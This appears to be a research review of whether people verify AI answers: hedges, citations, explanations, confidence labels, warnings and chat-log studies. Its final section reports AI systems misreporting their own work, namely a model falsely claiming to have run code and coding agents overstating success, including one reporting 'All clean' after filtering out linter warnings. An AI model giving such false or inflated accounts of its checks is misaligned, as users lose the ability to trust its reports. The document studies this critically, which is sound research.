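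The study also tested tone. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate is so imprecise that a large effect in either direction remains possible. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The estimate for right answers was almost as large but just missed statistical significance, so warmth may raise agreement in general. A phrase like "I've checked this" could have a different effect because, unlike a friendly tone, it is a statement about accuracy.

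Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate in this study. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity, so people could look up an answer and find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. Having to install a tracking extension put off most of the people who started the survey, and the page included a prominent "Web Search" button, so the amount of checking in the study is a poor guide to everyday use.

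### What carries over to more accurate models?

The effect of wording was largest when people only had to say what they would do. In the trivia game, replacing a plain opening with a doubtful one cut intended reliance by 77 points. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedging reduced agreement with the answers by at most 14 points, and logged link clicks did not detectably change. Some of this difference comes from the tasks, since the trivia players saw no answer, while the medical participants had an explanation and sources to judge. Even so, a survey of people's intentions to check doubtful answers is weak evidence of how many will check them.

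Most participants were paid volunteers with no personal stake in the questions they answered. A patient reading about their own symptoms has more reason to check, while an employee rushing through a routine task may have less. The answers were also short and fixed in advance, so the results apply less directly to long conversations or to a coding agent's report on a day's work.

These experiments differ from present use mainly in their error rate. In most of them the AI was wrong about half the time, and the models they used are now old. Accurate models have already made such experiments harder to design. *The Decision to Verify* was first planned around questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them.

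Hedging improves overall accuracy less when the AI is wrong less often. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people about 15 percentage points more accurate on questions that the AI got wrong. When half of the AI's answers are wrong, that adds about 7 points to overall accuracy. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the gain would be less than 1 point. If that AI's hedges were placed at random, most of the answers they led people to check would also be correct.

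Hedges are more useful when wrong answers are hedged more often than right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which five are wrong, and hedges ten, including three of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 30% among hedged answers and 2.2% among the rest. In the payroll example, a check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 2.8%, so the user should check the hedged answers and can reasonably skip checking the others.

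But users can then take a missing hedge as reassurance, even without the words "I'm certain", as the trivia players already did with plain statements. If the ten hedges included only one of the five wrong answers, 4.4% of the unhedged answers would be wrong. A user who had learned not to check those answers would lose an average of about 3 minutes on each.

This harm would be hard to detect in short experiments. If 5% of the AI's answers were wrong, about two-thirds of people answering eight questions would see no wrong answers. Researchers would need longer sessions or many more participants, and they would have to record whether people check right answers as well as wrong ones.

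## Do citations, explanations and "verified" marks replace checking?

Many users want sources so that they won't have to check, although sources are usually meant to make checking easier. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 77 chatbot users described what would make them more confident in an answer without double-checking it, and sources were their most common request.

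A link makes checking easier for users who open it, but it may just make the answer seem safer to those who only notice it. Explanations, confidence labels and "verified" marks can likewise give people something to check or a reason not to check.

### Sources and explanations compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations separately. Their 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a made-up AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with a short explanation, three links, both or neither.

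| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence in own final answer, Theta right / wrong (1–7) | Wanted to ask more, Theta right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 / 4.92 | 71.4% / 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 / 5.47 | 28.2% / 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 / 5.43 | 34.4% / 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 / 5.61 | 12.7% / 25.6% |

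Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. But explanations led people to accept more answers of either kind, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (Without either, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

The last column is the closest measure of whether people felt they needed to know more. After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. Explanations satisfied people equally well whether Theta was right or wrong. People who saw only sources were more likely to have a question when Theta was wrong, which suggests that some noticed a conflict.

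Sources helped even though participants opened them for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right final answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. This difference may overstate the benefit of opening a source, because people who click may be more careful anyway. Although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened one still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when Theta was wrong. Some may have looked at the information without taking it in, like the operators in the spacecraft experiments.

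An explanation can also contain evidence that the answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the Brazil question, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, so Brazil has about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People could have found these contradictions without leaving the page, but they accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

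Whether sources or explanations lead to more correct final answers depends on how accurate the AI is. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 31.8% of the time with sources alone and 17.2% with explanations alone. When Theta was right, they answered correctly 73.4% of the time with sources alone and 78.2% with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, explanations alone would produce more correct answers than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. A developer who looks only at users' overall accuracy could then favour explanations, even though they lead users to accept more of the AI's errors. Giving people both worked better than giving them explanations alone, whether Theta was right or wrong.

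### Links that don't support the answer

AI systems sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support what they say. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, some of whom saw AI-written search answers with references and some without. The references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid references, including broken and invented ones, increased both as much as valid references did.

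In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even random citations raised trust. Participants trusted the answers less when they checked the citations, but those who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Both experiments measured trust with ratings, so they don't show that an invalid citation makes people check less. Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. A click can therefore come from interest in the subject as well as doubt about the answer.

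A user who opens an irrelevant link at least has a chance to notice the problem. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which people who opened a source adopted the answer 58% of the time if the source supported it and 16% if it was unrelated. Only six people took part, so the exact figures mean little. But an irrelevant citation clearly can't make an answer easier to check as a good one does, and it can only reassure users who don't open it.

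### Do explanations make people look at evidence less?

In the Theta experiment, participants opened a link for 28.2% of correct answers that had no explanation and 25.0% of those that had one, a difference that chance could explain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues report a clearer drop in checking in *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Two evidence documents were a click away on the same page, and participants used them less often when the AI also explained its verdict. They still used them when an explanation seemed weak.

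Before the main experiment, the researchers watched a few people try the task with no time limit. Participants often read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true. People may be unusually careful when they are being watched, but this suggests that at least some will readily read evidence when it is on the page and they have time.

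Explanations can also make errors harder to catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared full source text, retrieved passages and AI-written explanations as aids for people judging data that an AI had extracted from documents. The explanations let people judge the data quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge explanations when they can't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates an AI's solutions to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the solutions were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material. One group saw a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Others saw a summary of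 the trace, an explanation written afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
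| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people to accept answers whether right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell which are right. The table supports this only in part. The explanation in favour of an answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the trace judged answers as accurately overall as people who saw arguments for and against.

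The advantage of showing both sides is also uncertain. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 7 percentage points lower with both sides shown, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated 83.0% of the explanations in favour of the AI's answer as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, although a different model had written them afterwards. They rated only 56.5% of the reasoning traces as helpful in this way. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

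Arguments for and against an answer can help people judge it when they have no other help, but may lead them to skip a better check when one is available. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a diagram that set out both sides, and people opened fewer links when they saw it.

### Confidence and source labels

Labels are shorter than explanations and give people less to examine. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several of them on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had no label, and others had one of these:

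- high or low confidence, in plain text or in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", or one advising the user to double-check

Participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. The same participants gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, although neither had a large effect. One of the wrong answers gave a starting drug dose that was five times too high.

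Ratings often did not differ detectably between screenshots with and without an indicator. When participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer detectably affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Feedback also mattered far more than presentation with the confident human advisers.

The experiment doesn't show whether labels affect checking. Participants rated screenshots of someone else's conversation, which had no links to open, so the source icons could only reassure them. A small change in how accurate an answer seems would also affect checking mainly among people who were already unsure whether it was worthwhile.

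### Warnings and reminders to check

A standing notice that AI can make mistakes seems to have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how users respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

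In an experiment with 400 people, which the review also covers, Bo and colleagues compared a standing disclaimer with two other measures. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people use good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or rejecting it when it was right.

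In an experiment by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A more specific disclaimer, about the chatbot's uncertain training data, also had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes mattered more.

General warnings probably do little because most people already know that AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A notice attached to every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

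Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general warnings and preferred guidance that told them to check results. They asked people to mark which phrases they liked or found helpful, but did not test whether the guidance led anyone to check. Skitka's "Verify" prompts had no detectable effect on errors.

Telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which this information helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Specific information can lead users to expect more errors in the answers that most need checking without changing what they expect of the rest.

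Warnings may also change users' checking without researchers noticing. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification.

### "I verified this"

No published experiment appears to have varied only a sentence such as "I verified this" or "I double-checked" and measured whether people checked less. The evidence on such claims comes from interviews and studies of related cues.

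Before their experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about possible confidence labels. A 23-year-old who used AI every week said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would think "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another participant said that links made it seem as if the AI had actually done research. If many people think this way, statements of confidence and links can lead users to believe that an answer has been checked, even when the model doesn't say so.

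Tools for checking can also reassure people who don't use them. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) describes an AI tool with buttons for viewing sources, double-checking and comparing answers. These features raised participants' trust in its output. One participant said that offering them at all showed concern for reliability.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a "verified" label used in an economics course at a UK university. A teaching assistant checked AI-made podcasts, question lists and study guides against the course documents, and revised or regenerated weak sections. Students then received the materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". According to interviews and feedback from 36 students, the label gave them a reason to use the materials but did not stop them from scrutinising the content.

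That is mildly reassuring, but no group received the same materials without the label, and students' reports of how carefully they checked may not match what they did. The label was also true, and students knew who had checked the materials. An assistant's assurance about its own answer comes with neither an independent check nor a person who can be held accountable.

Research on placebo explanations shows how people might respond to an empty claim. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people recommendations from a prototype nutrition app. Some saw a real explanation, some saw one that conveyed no information, and some saw none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. However, the groups were too small to show that the two kinds were equally effective, and the study measured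 trust rather than whether people checked the recommendations. An empty explanation also differs from "I verified this", which makes a factual claim and would be useful if users could rely on it.

Website trust seals show that a mark of verification can mislead. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Certifiers did little to verify applicants, so untrustworthy sites could get seals and had a strong reason to seek them.

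AI models don't apply for seals, so the selection effect in Edelman's study may not occur with them. But a model can write "I verified this" whether or not it has checked anything. Edelman examined whether a seal is good evidence, and Eiband and colleagues studied people's reactions. Neither study measured whether people checked less.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle the matter by varying whether an AI assistant says it has checked its answer independently of whether the answer is correct. Participants would use the assistant to answer payroll questions and could look up the official guidance themselves. They would earn money for correct final answers but lose a little for the time they take, so checking would have both a benefit and a cost.

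| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of checking | "I double-checked this against the guidance" | The same sentence |
| No claim | A neutral sentence of the same length | The same neutral sentence |

The neutral sentence matters because longer answers can raise confidence on their own. Each question should have a right and a wrong answer, and researchers should randomly assign which one each participant sees. Otherwise, an especially tempting wrong answer could make the claim's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

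Each person should see a claim of checking on either every answer or none. If the claim appeared on only some answers, its absence from the others might act as a warning. A third group could see "I'm certain this is right", to test whether a claim of checking has more effect than stated confidence. A fourth could see the claim with a link to a record of the check, to test whether evidence changes the claim's effect.

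The log should include opened links, web searches and requests for proof. It should also separate checks against web pages from checks with other AI systems, because some participants in *The Decision to Verify* checked the chatbot's answers with another AI.

Researchers also need to know whether each check worked, so they should ask participants what they found. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about chatbots were not detectably more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A log of page visits would not show that difference.

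The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people check 25% of answers without the claim and 20% with it. A standard formula gives the number of observations needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of checking. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 observations per group.

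The formula assumes independent observations, such as one answer per person, but several answers from the same person are not independent because checking is largely a habit. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened one for all four answers that had sources. With habits that strong, four answers from one person count as only about 1.3 independent observations, so each group would still need a little over 800 people.

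By the same calculation, an experiment with 308 people in two equal groups would reliably detect only a fall of about 11 percentage points or more. If it detected no change in link clicks, clicks could still have fallen by 5 points.

Testing whether the claim reduces checking more on wrong answers than on right ones would take about four times as many observations as the main comparison, for a difference of the same size. That test also works best when half of the answers are wrong, which may make participants unusually wary. The main comparison doesn't need so many wrong answers, so researchers could repeat it with an assistant that is wrong only 5% of the time.

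Whether a 5-point fall wastes or saves time depends on the error rate. In the earlier payroll example, skipping a check loses an average of 13 minutes if 10% of the answers are wrong. If the claim led users to skip checks on another 5% of answers, they would lose an average of about 39 seconds per answer. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, they would save about 10 seconds per answer.

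## How often do people check AI answers in everyday use?

Most people who use AI chatbots say they check the answers at least sometimes. But click records suggest they open the sources for only a small share of answers.

### What people say

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The survey listed seven ways to verify an answer, including discussing the topic with a friend, so people probably didn't have to do much to count as sometimes verifying. People most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

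In the same month, Kelley and colleagues asked people an open question about checking and received 890 usable answers. About 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 18% simply answered no. The share who said they always checked was 13%, about nine times the share in the other survey, which shows how much the question affects the answers. Among those who explained why they didn't check, one wrote "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step", and others had stopped checking as they came to trust the AI. About one in nine said they checked when an answer looked suspicious, which would not catch a plausible error.

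Other surveys found less checking. A survey by the cybersecurity company F-Secure (2026) found that 29.9% of users regularly checked chatbot answers, 34.6% sometimes did, and 35.5% rarely or never did. Yet 89.5% considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

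These figures conflict less than they seem to, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say they sometimes check. If everyone checked a random 1% of answers, about 95% of people would have checked at least one after 300 answers each. The surveys measure how many people check, so a figure as high as 94.7% could occur even if people check very few of the answers they get.

It is also unclear how closely people's stated habits match their behaviour. In *Verification Without Distrust*, 67.3% of 153 frequent users, mostly students, agreed that they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it. Answers to this question had no detectable correlation with trust in chatbots (r = 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). In *The Decision to Verify*, which recorded the pages people opened, trust strongly predicted checking. The survey could have missed a weak relationship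 because it measured trust and checking with one question each. Some people may also report the checking they think they ought to do.

### What people open

Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* reports Pew's finding that people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

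The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, because Google shows them only for some searches. Many searches also need no checking. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten US adults say they read AI search summaries, so even a small effect would matter.

People also left most references alone when they had a reason to check them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5.

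Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and a low click rate doesn't always mean that students checked too little. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. If the rates are shares of references, a 12% rate means students opened about one per answer, which may be enough.

### What users write next

Conversation logs cover far more people, and they record what users did with their own questions. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. The latest conversations are from October 2025, so the logs don't cover today's models.

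A language model sorted the users' messages. It first set aside pairs in which the answer made no checkable claim or the user did not respond to it, which left 368,644 qualifying pairs. It then gave each reply one of three labels. If an assistant cites official guidance for an overtime rule, the labels would work like this:

- "Where does it say that?" is checking, because the user asks for support or confirmation.
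- "The guidance says 40 hours, not 45" is challenging, because the user disputes the answer.
- "Now add holiday pay" is accepting, because the user carries on.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of qualifying answers. Biswas and Lin call this scrutiny, but it is not the share of answers that people verified. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, though it only sends the user back to the system that gave the answer, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* found. The model's labels are also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of checking labels, 92% of challenging labels and 81% of accepting labels, but did not measure how many checks the model had missed.

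Users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers on average, but they did so much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, they checked or challenged at least 70.6% of answers, so the average describes few conversations well.

### Authority without links

Attribution language, such as "research suggests", appeared in 31.9% of qualifying answers, about 24 times the 1.33% that included web addresses. The two were almost uncorrelated, so answers with attribution language were hardly more likely to include an address than those without it.

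The true gap is probably smaller. A human reviewer checked a small sample of the answers the software had flagged for attribution and agreed with only 67% of the flags. Applying that rate cuts 31.9% to about 21%, and the ratio to about 16 to 1, although the software may also have missed some attribution.

The logs also omit links that users saw. Ouyang and Narechania found references within the text of answers on all nine systems they tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, but only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in the logs contain a written web address. Perplexity's records keep some sources in separate fields, but the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no such fields. The 1.33% therefore includes only addresses that remained in the logged text, and many more users may have had a source to open.

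### Which wording came before scrutiny

Biswas and Lin used relative risk ratios to compare answers with and without a given feature. For checking, the calculation is

(checks ÷ acceptances, with the feature) ÷ (checks ÷ acceptances, without it)

A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio above 1 means users checked more often, relative to accepting, when the feature was present. The researchers adjusted the ratios for the conversation's topic and type of request, the position and length of the answer, and the AI model. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

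| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ("may be") | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Verification prompt (advice to check) | 1.23 (1.18–1.28) | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Attribution ("research suggests") | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.07 (1.04–1.10) |
| Claim of evidence ("the evidence shows") | 1.27 (1.11–1.44) | 1.22 (1.06–1.39) |
| Confidence ("I am certain") | 0.96 (0.84–1.11) | 1.08 (1.05–1.11) |
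| Web address (rougher adjustment for AI model) | 1.73 (1.51–1.99) | 1.86 (1.68–2.07) |

Most of these associations are small. If users checked 13 and challenged 16 of every 100 answers without hedges, the ratios for uncertainty would correspond to about 14 checks and 16 challenges per 100 hedged answers. The features of an answer also predicted users' behavior poorly. A model that used only these features scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592.

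The result for confidence is the most relevant to phrases like "I'm certain", but it is inconclusive. The interval for checking runs from 16% less to 11% more, which is consistent with a modest change in either direction or none. Users challenged confident answers slightly more often. But when Biswas and Lin analysed 11 groups of WildChat models separately, confident wording was associated with less scrutiny in six groups and more in none. This is consistent with confidence discouraging checking, but the analysis was exploratory and has the same problems as the main one. None of the features was a claim that the AI had checked its answer, such as "I verified this".

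### Why reassuring words can come before more scrutiny

In the logs, users more often questioned answers that contained attribution, claims of evidence or links, even though these features sound reassuring and even invalid references raised trust in experiments. This does not mean the features made users suspicious.

Assistants tend to cite research on the kinds of question that people want to check anyway. Suppose attribution makes users a little less likely to question an answer on any topic, but appears mostly in answers to factual questions:

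| | Questioned, with attribution | Questioned, without attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 210 of 600 (35%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Help with writing | 8 of 100 (8%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both together | 218 of 700 (31%) | 250 of 1,300 (19%) |

In this invented example, attribution reduces scrutiny in both rows but is associated with more scrutiny when the rows are combined. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic to avoid this problem, but they used only seven broad topics and assigned them based on the user's first message. A question about a drug interaction and one about a capital city could both fall under "Seeking Information".

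Comparing AI models raises the same problem. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of qualifying answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a later version of GPT-4o. The newer model probably had different users or was asked harder questions, since better answers are unlikely to have made people more suspicious.

A user's scepticism can also lead the AI to attribute its answer to a source. Someone who asks for a source is likely to get an answer that mentions one, and may question that answer too. After a check, the user's next message was another check 21.9% of the time, compared with 8.2% after an acceptance. About four-fifths of that gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, so most of it reflects differences between conversations. The ratios in the table are not adjusted for whether the user had questioned an earlier answer.

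Features also occur together, as in "Research suggests this may help", which contains both attribution and a hedge. Biswas and Lin analysed one feature at a time, so the ratio for attribution includes any effect of accompanying hedges.

The logs don't capture checks made outside the chat, and checks that confirm an answer are less likely to leave a trace than checks that find an error. Suppose a payroll clerk follows a link to the official guidance. If the guidance supports the answer, the clerk carries on and the log records an acceptance. If it contradicts the answer, the clerk may return with a correction, which the log records as a challenge. Links could therefore lead to more challenges by helping people find errors, even if some users see a link and feel no need to check.

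Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a smaller log study, has the same blind spot. It covers 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced work such as code or a document, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share in which they questioned its reasoning was 3.1 points lower. Anthropic suggests that users may see less need to question work that looks finished. But users may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the chat, and facts may have mattered less in those tasks.

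Finally, Biswas and Lin could study only users who sent another message. If reassurance works mainly by ending conversations, logs like these could make it look as if it encourages scrutiny. Suppose that of 100 people who read a plain answer, 70 carry on, 20 question it and 10 leave. Of another 100 who read a more reassuring version, 40 carry on, 18 question it and 42 leave satisfied. Fewer people question the reassuring version, but the log omits everyone who left, so the rate of scrutiny appears to rise from 22% (20 of 90) to 31% (18 of 58).

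### What logs and experiments can each establish

Logs are a better guide than experiments to what assistants write and how users respond when they ask their own questions. Researchers choose the wording and the tasks in experiments, so no experiment could have found that attribution is common in real answers, or that much of the scrutiny occurs in a small share of conversations. But people may share their conversations publicly because the AI made a striking mistake, so the rates in these logs may not hold for users in general.

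Experiments are better at finding causes, because random assignment separates a phrase's effect from the effects of the topic or the user. In experiments, researchers can also record who stops asking questions, and they know which answers are wrong. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were accurate, so the 28.7% scrutiny rate could be too low, too high or about right.

An AI company could combine the two by randomly varying a phrase in its own product. It would need to count users who leave as well as those who reply, and record which sources they open. It would miss checks made elsewhere, but it could learn whether the phrase changes what people do when they ask their own questions.

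## How often are an AI's claims of having checked false, and can they be caught?

In April 2025, the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model without giving it any tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* reports that o3 still claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. These claims had to be false because o3 had no way to run code.

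Coding agents can now run code and usually do. Their false claims are harder to spot, because an agent may report a check it really ran and then draw a conclusion that the check doesn't support. But agents leave logs of their commands and output, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

### How many work reports contain an unsupported claim?

A work report is an agent's account of what it did and what it established, given at the end of a task or stage. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers logged while using coding agents on public software projects. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher labelled each report by comparing it with the preceding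 conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unsupported claim about the agent's work, which Yang and colleagues call "unfaithful". Of those 162, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Sampling error could shift the overall share by about 4.5 percentage points either way.

Yang and colleagues labelled claims somewhat leniently. They did not count a claim as unsupported just because the agent had run no test, and they left it unresolved if the records were inconclusive. Reports with unresolved claims stayed in the total, so the true share may be higher. Developers who publish their logs are mostly early adopters working in the open, so reports written inside companies may differ.

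The 37% is not the share of claims of checking that are false, because most reports contain several claims, many of which have nothing to do with checking. Yang and colleagues later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and the accuracy figures they give imply that 484, or about one in five, were unsupported.

To see what goes wrong, the researchers sorted a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

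| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally. It hung on the user's next try. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14. It had grown to 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated it as the cause. |
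| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy. The health check had examined the previous version. |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories.)

Only 21 of the 339 claims (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In one of these, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for mistakes and untidy formatting, and filtered the output down to a line that read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that Biome had run, and a later check found a formatting error. In another 56 claims (16.5%), more than twice as many, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of something further, as with the plugin.

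That ratio depends on what users notice. A user who restarts the plugin sees it hang, but may never learn that an agent filtered out Biome's warnings. If the random sample had the same mix, about 30 of its 2,356 claims would misreport a check's outcome. Yang and colleagues don't say how many claims described a check, so the share of those that are false is unknown. The 37% can't be used as an estimate of that share, because an unsupported claim can be as minor as a miscounted to-do list.

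### When tests pass and the work isn't done

In one session, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase). The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then uploaded the result to a new branch (a separate line of changes) in the project's main repository and reported "Done."

But the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and nothing had changed there. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried uploading to a different branch name, which had no effect, then found the contributor's copy and uploaded the merged code there. It then confirmed the pull request was ready to merge.

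The test results were true and were good evidence that the merged code worked, but they could not show that it had reached the right place. A suspicious user who opened the test log would have found 225 passes and might have been reassured, so inspectable evidence helps only if it bears on the claim in question. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents state which version they checked and under what conditions, point to the record, and list what remains unverified. Here the agent could have reported that it had merged and tested the changes but had not confirmed that the pull request was up to date.

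In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.29 further messages to sort these problems out. The agent's responses and commands took 12.71 minutes on average. The median was 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

These times leave out the user's reading, thinking and typing, so they don't measure human labour. They also include work the task needed anyway, such as uploading the code to the right place. They cover only problems that a user caught, so the effect of unnoticed problems is unknown.

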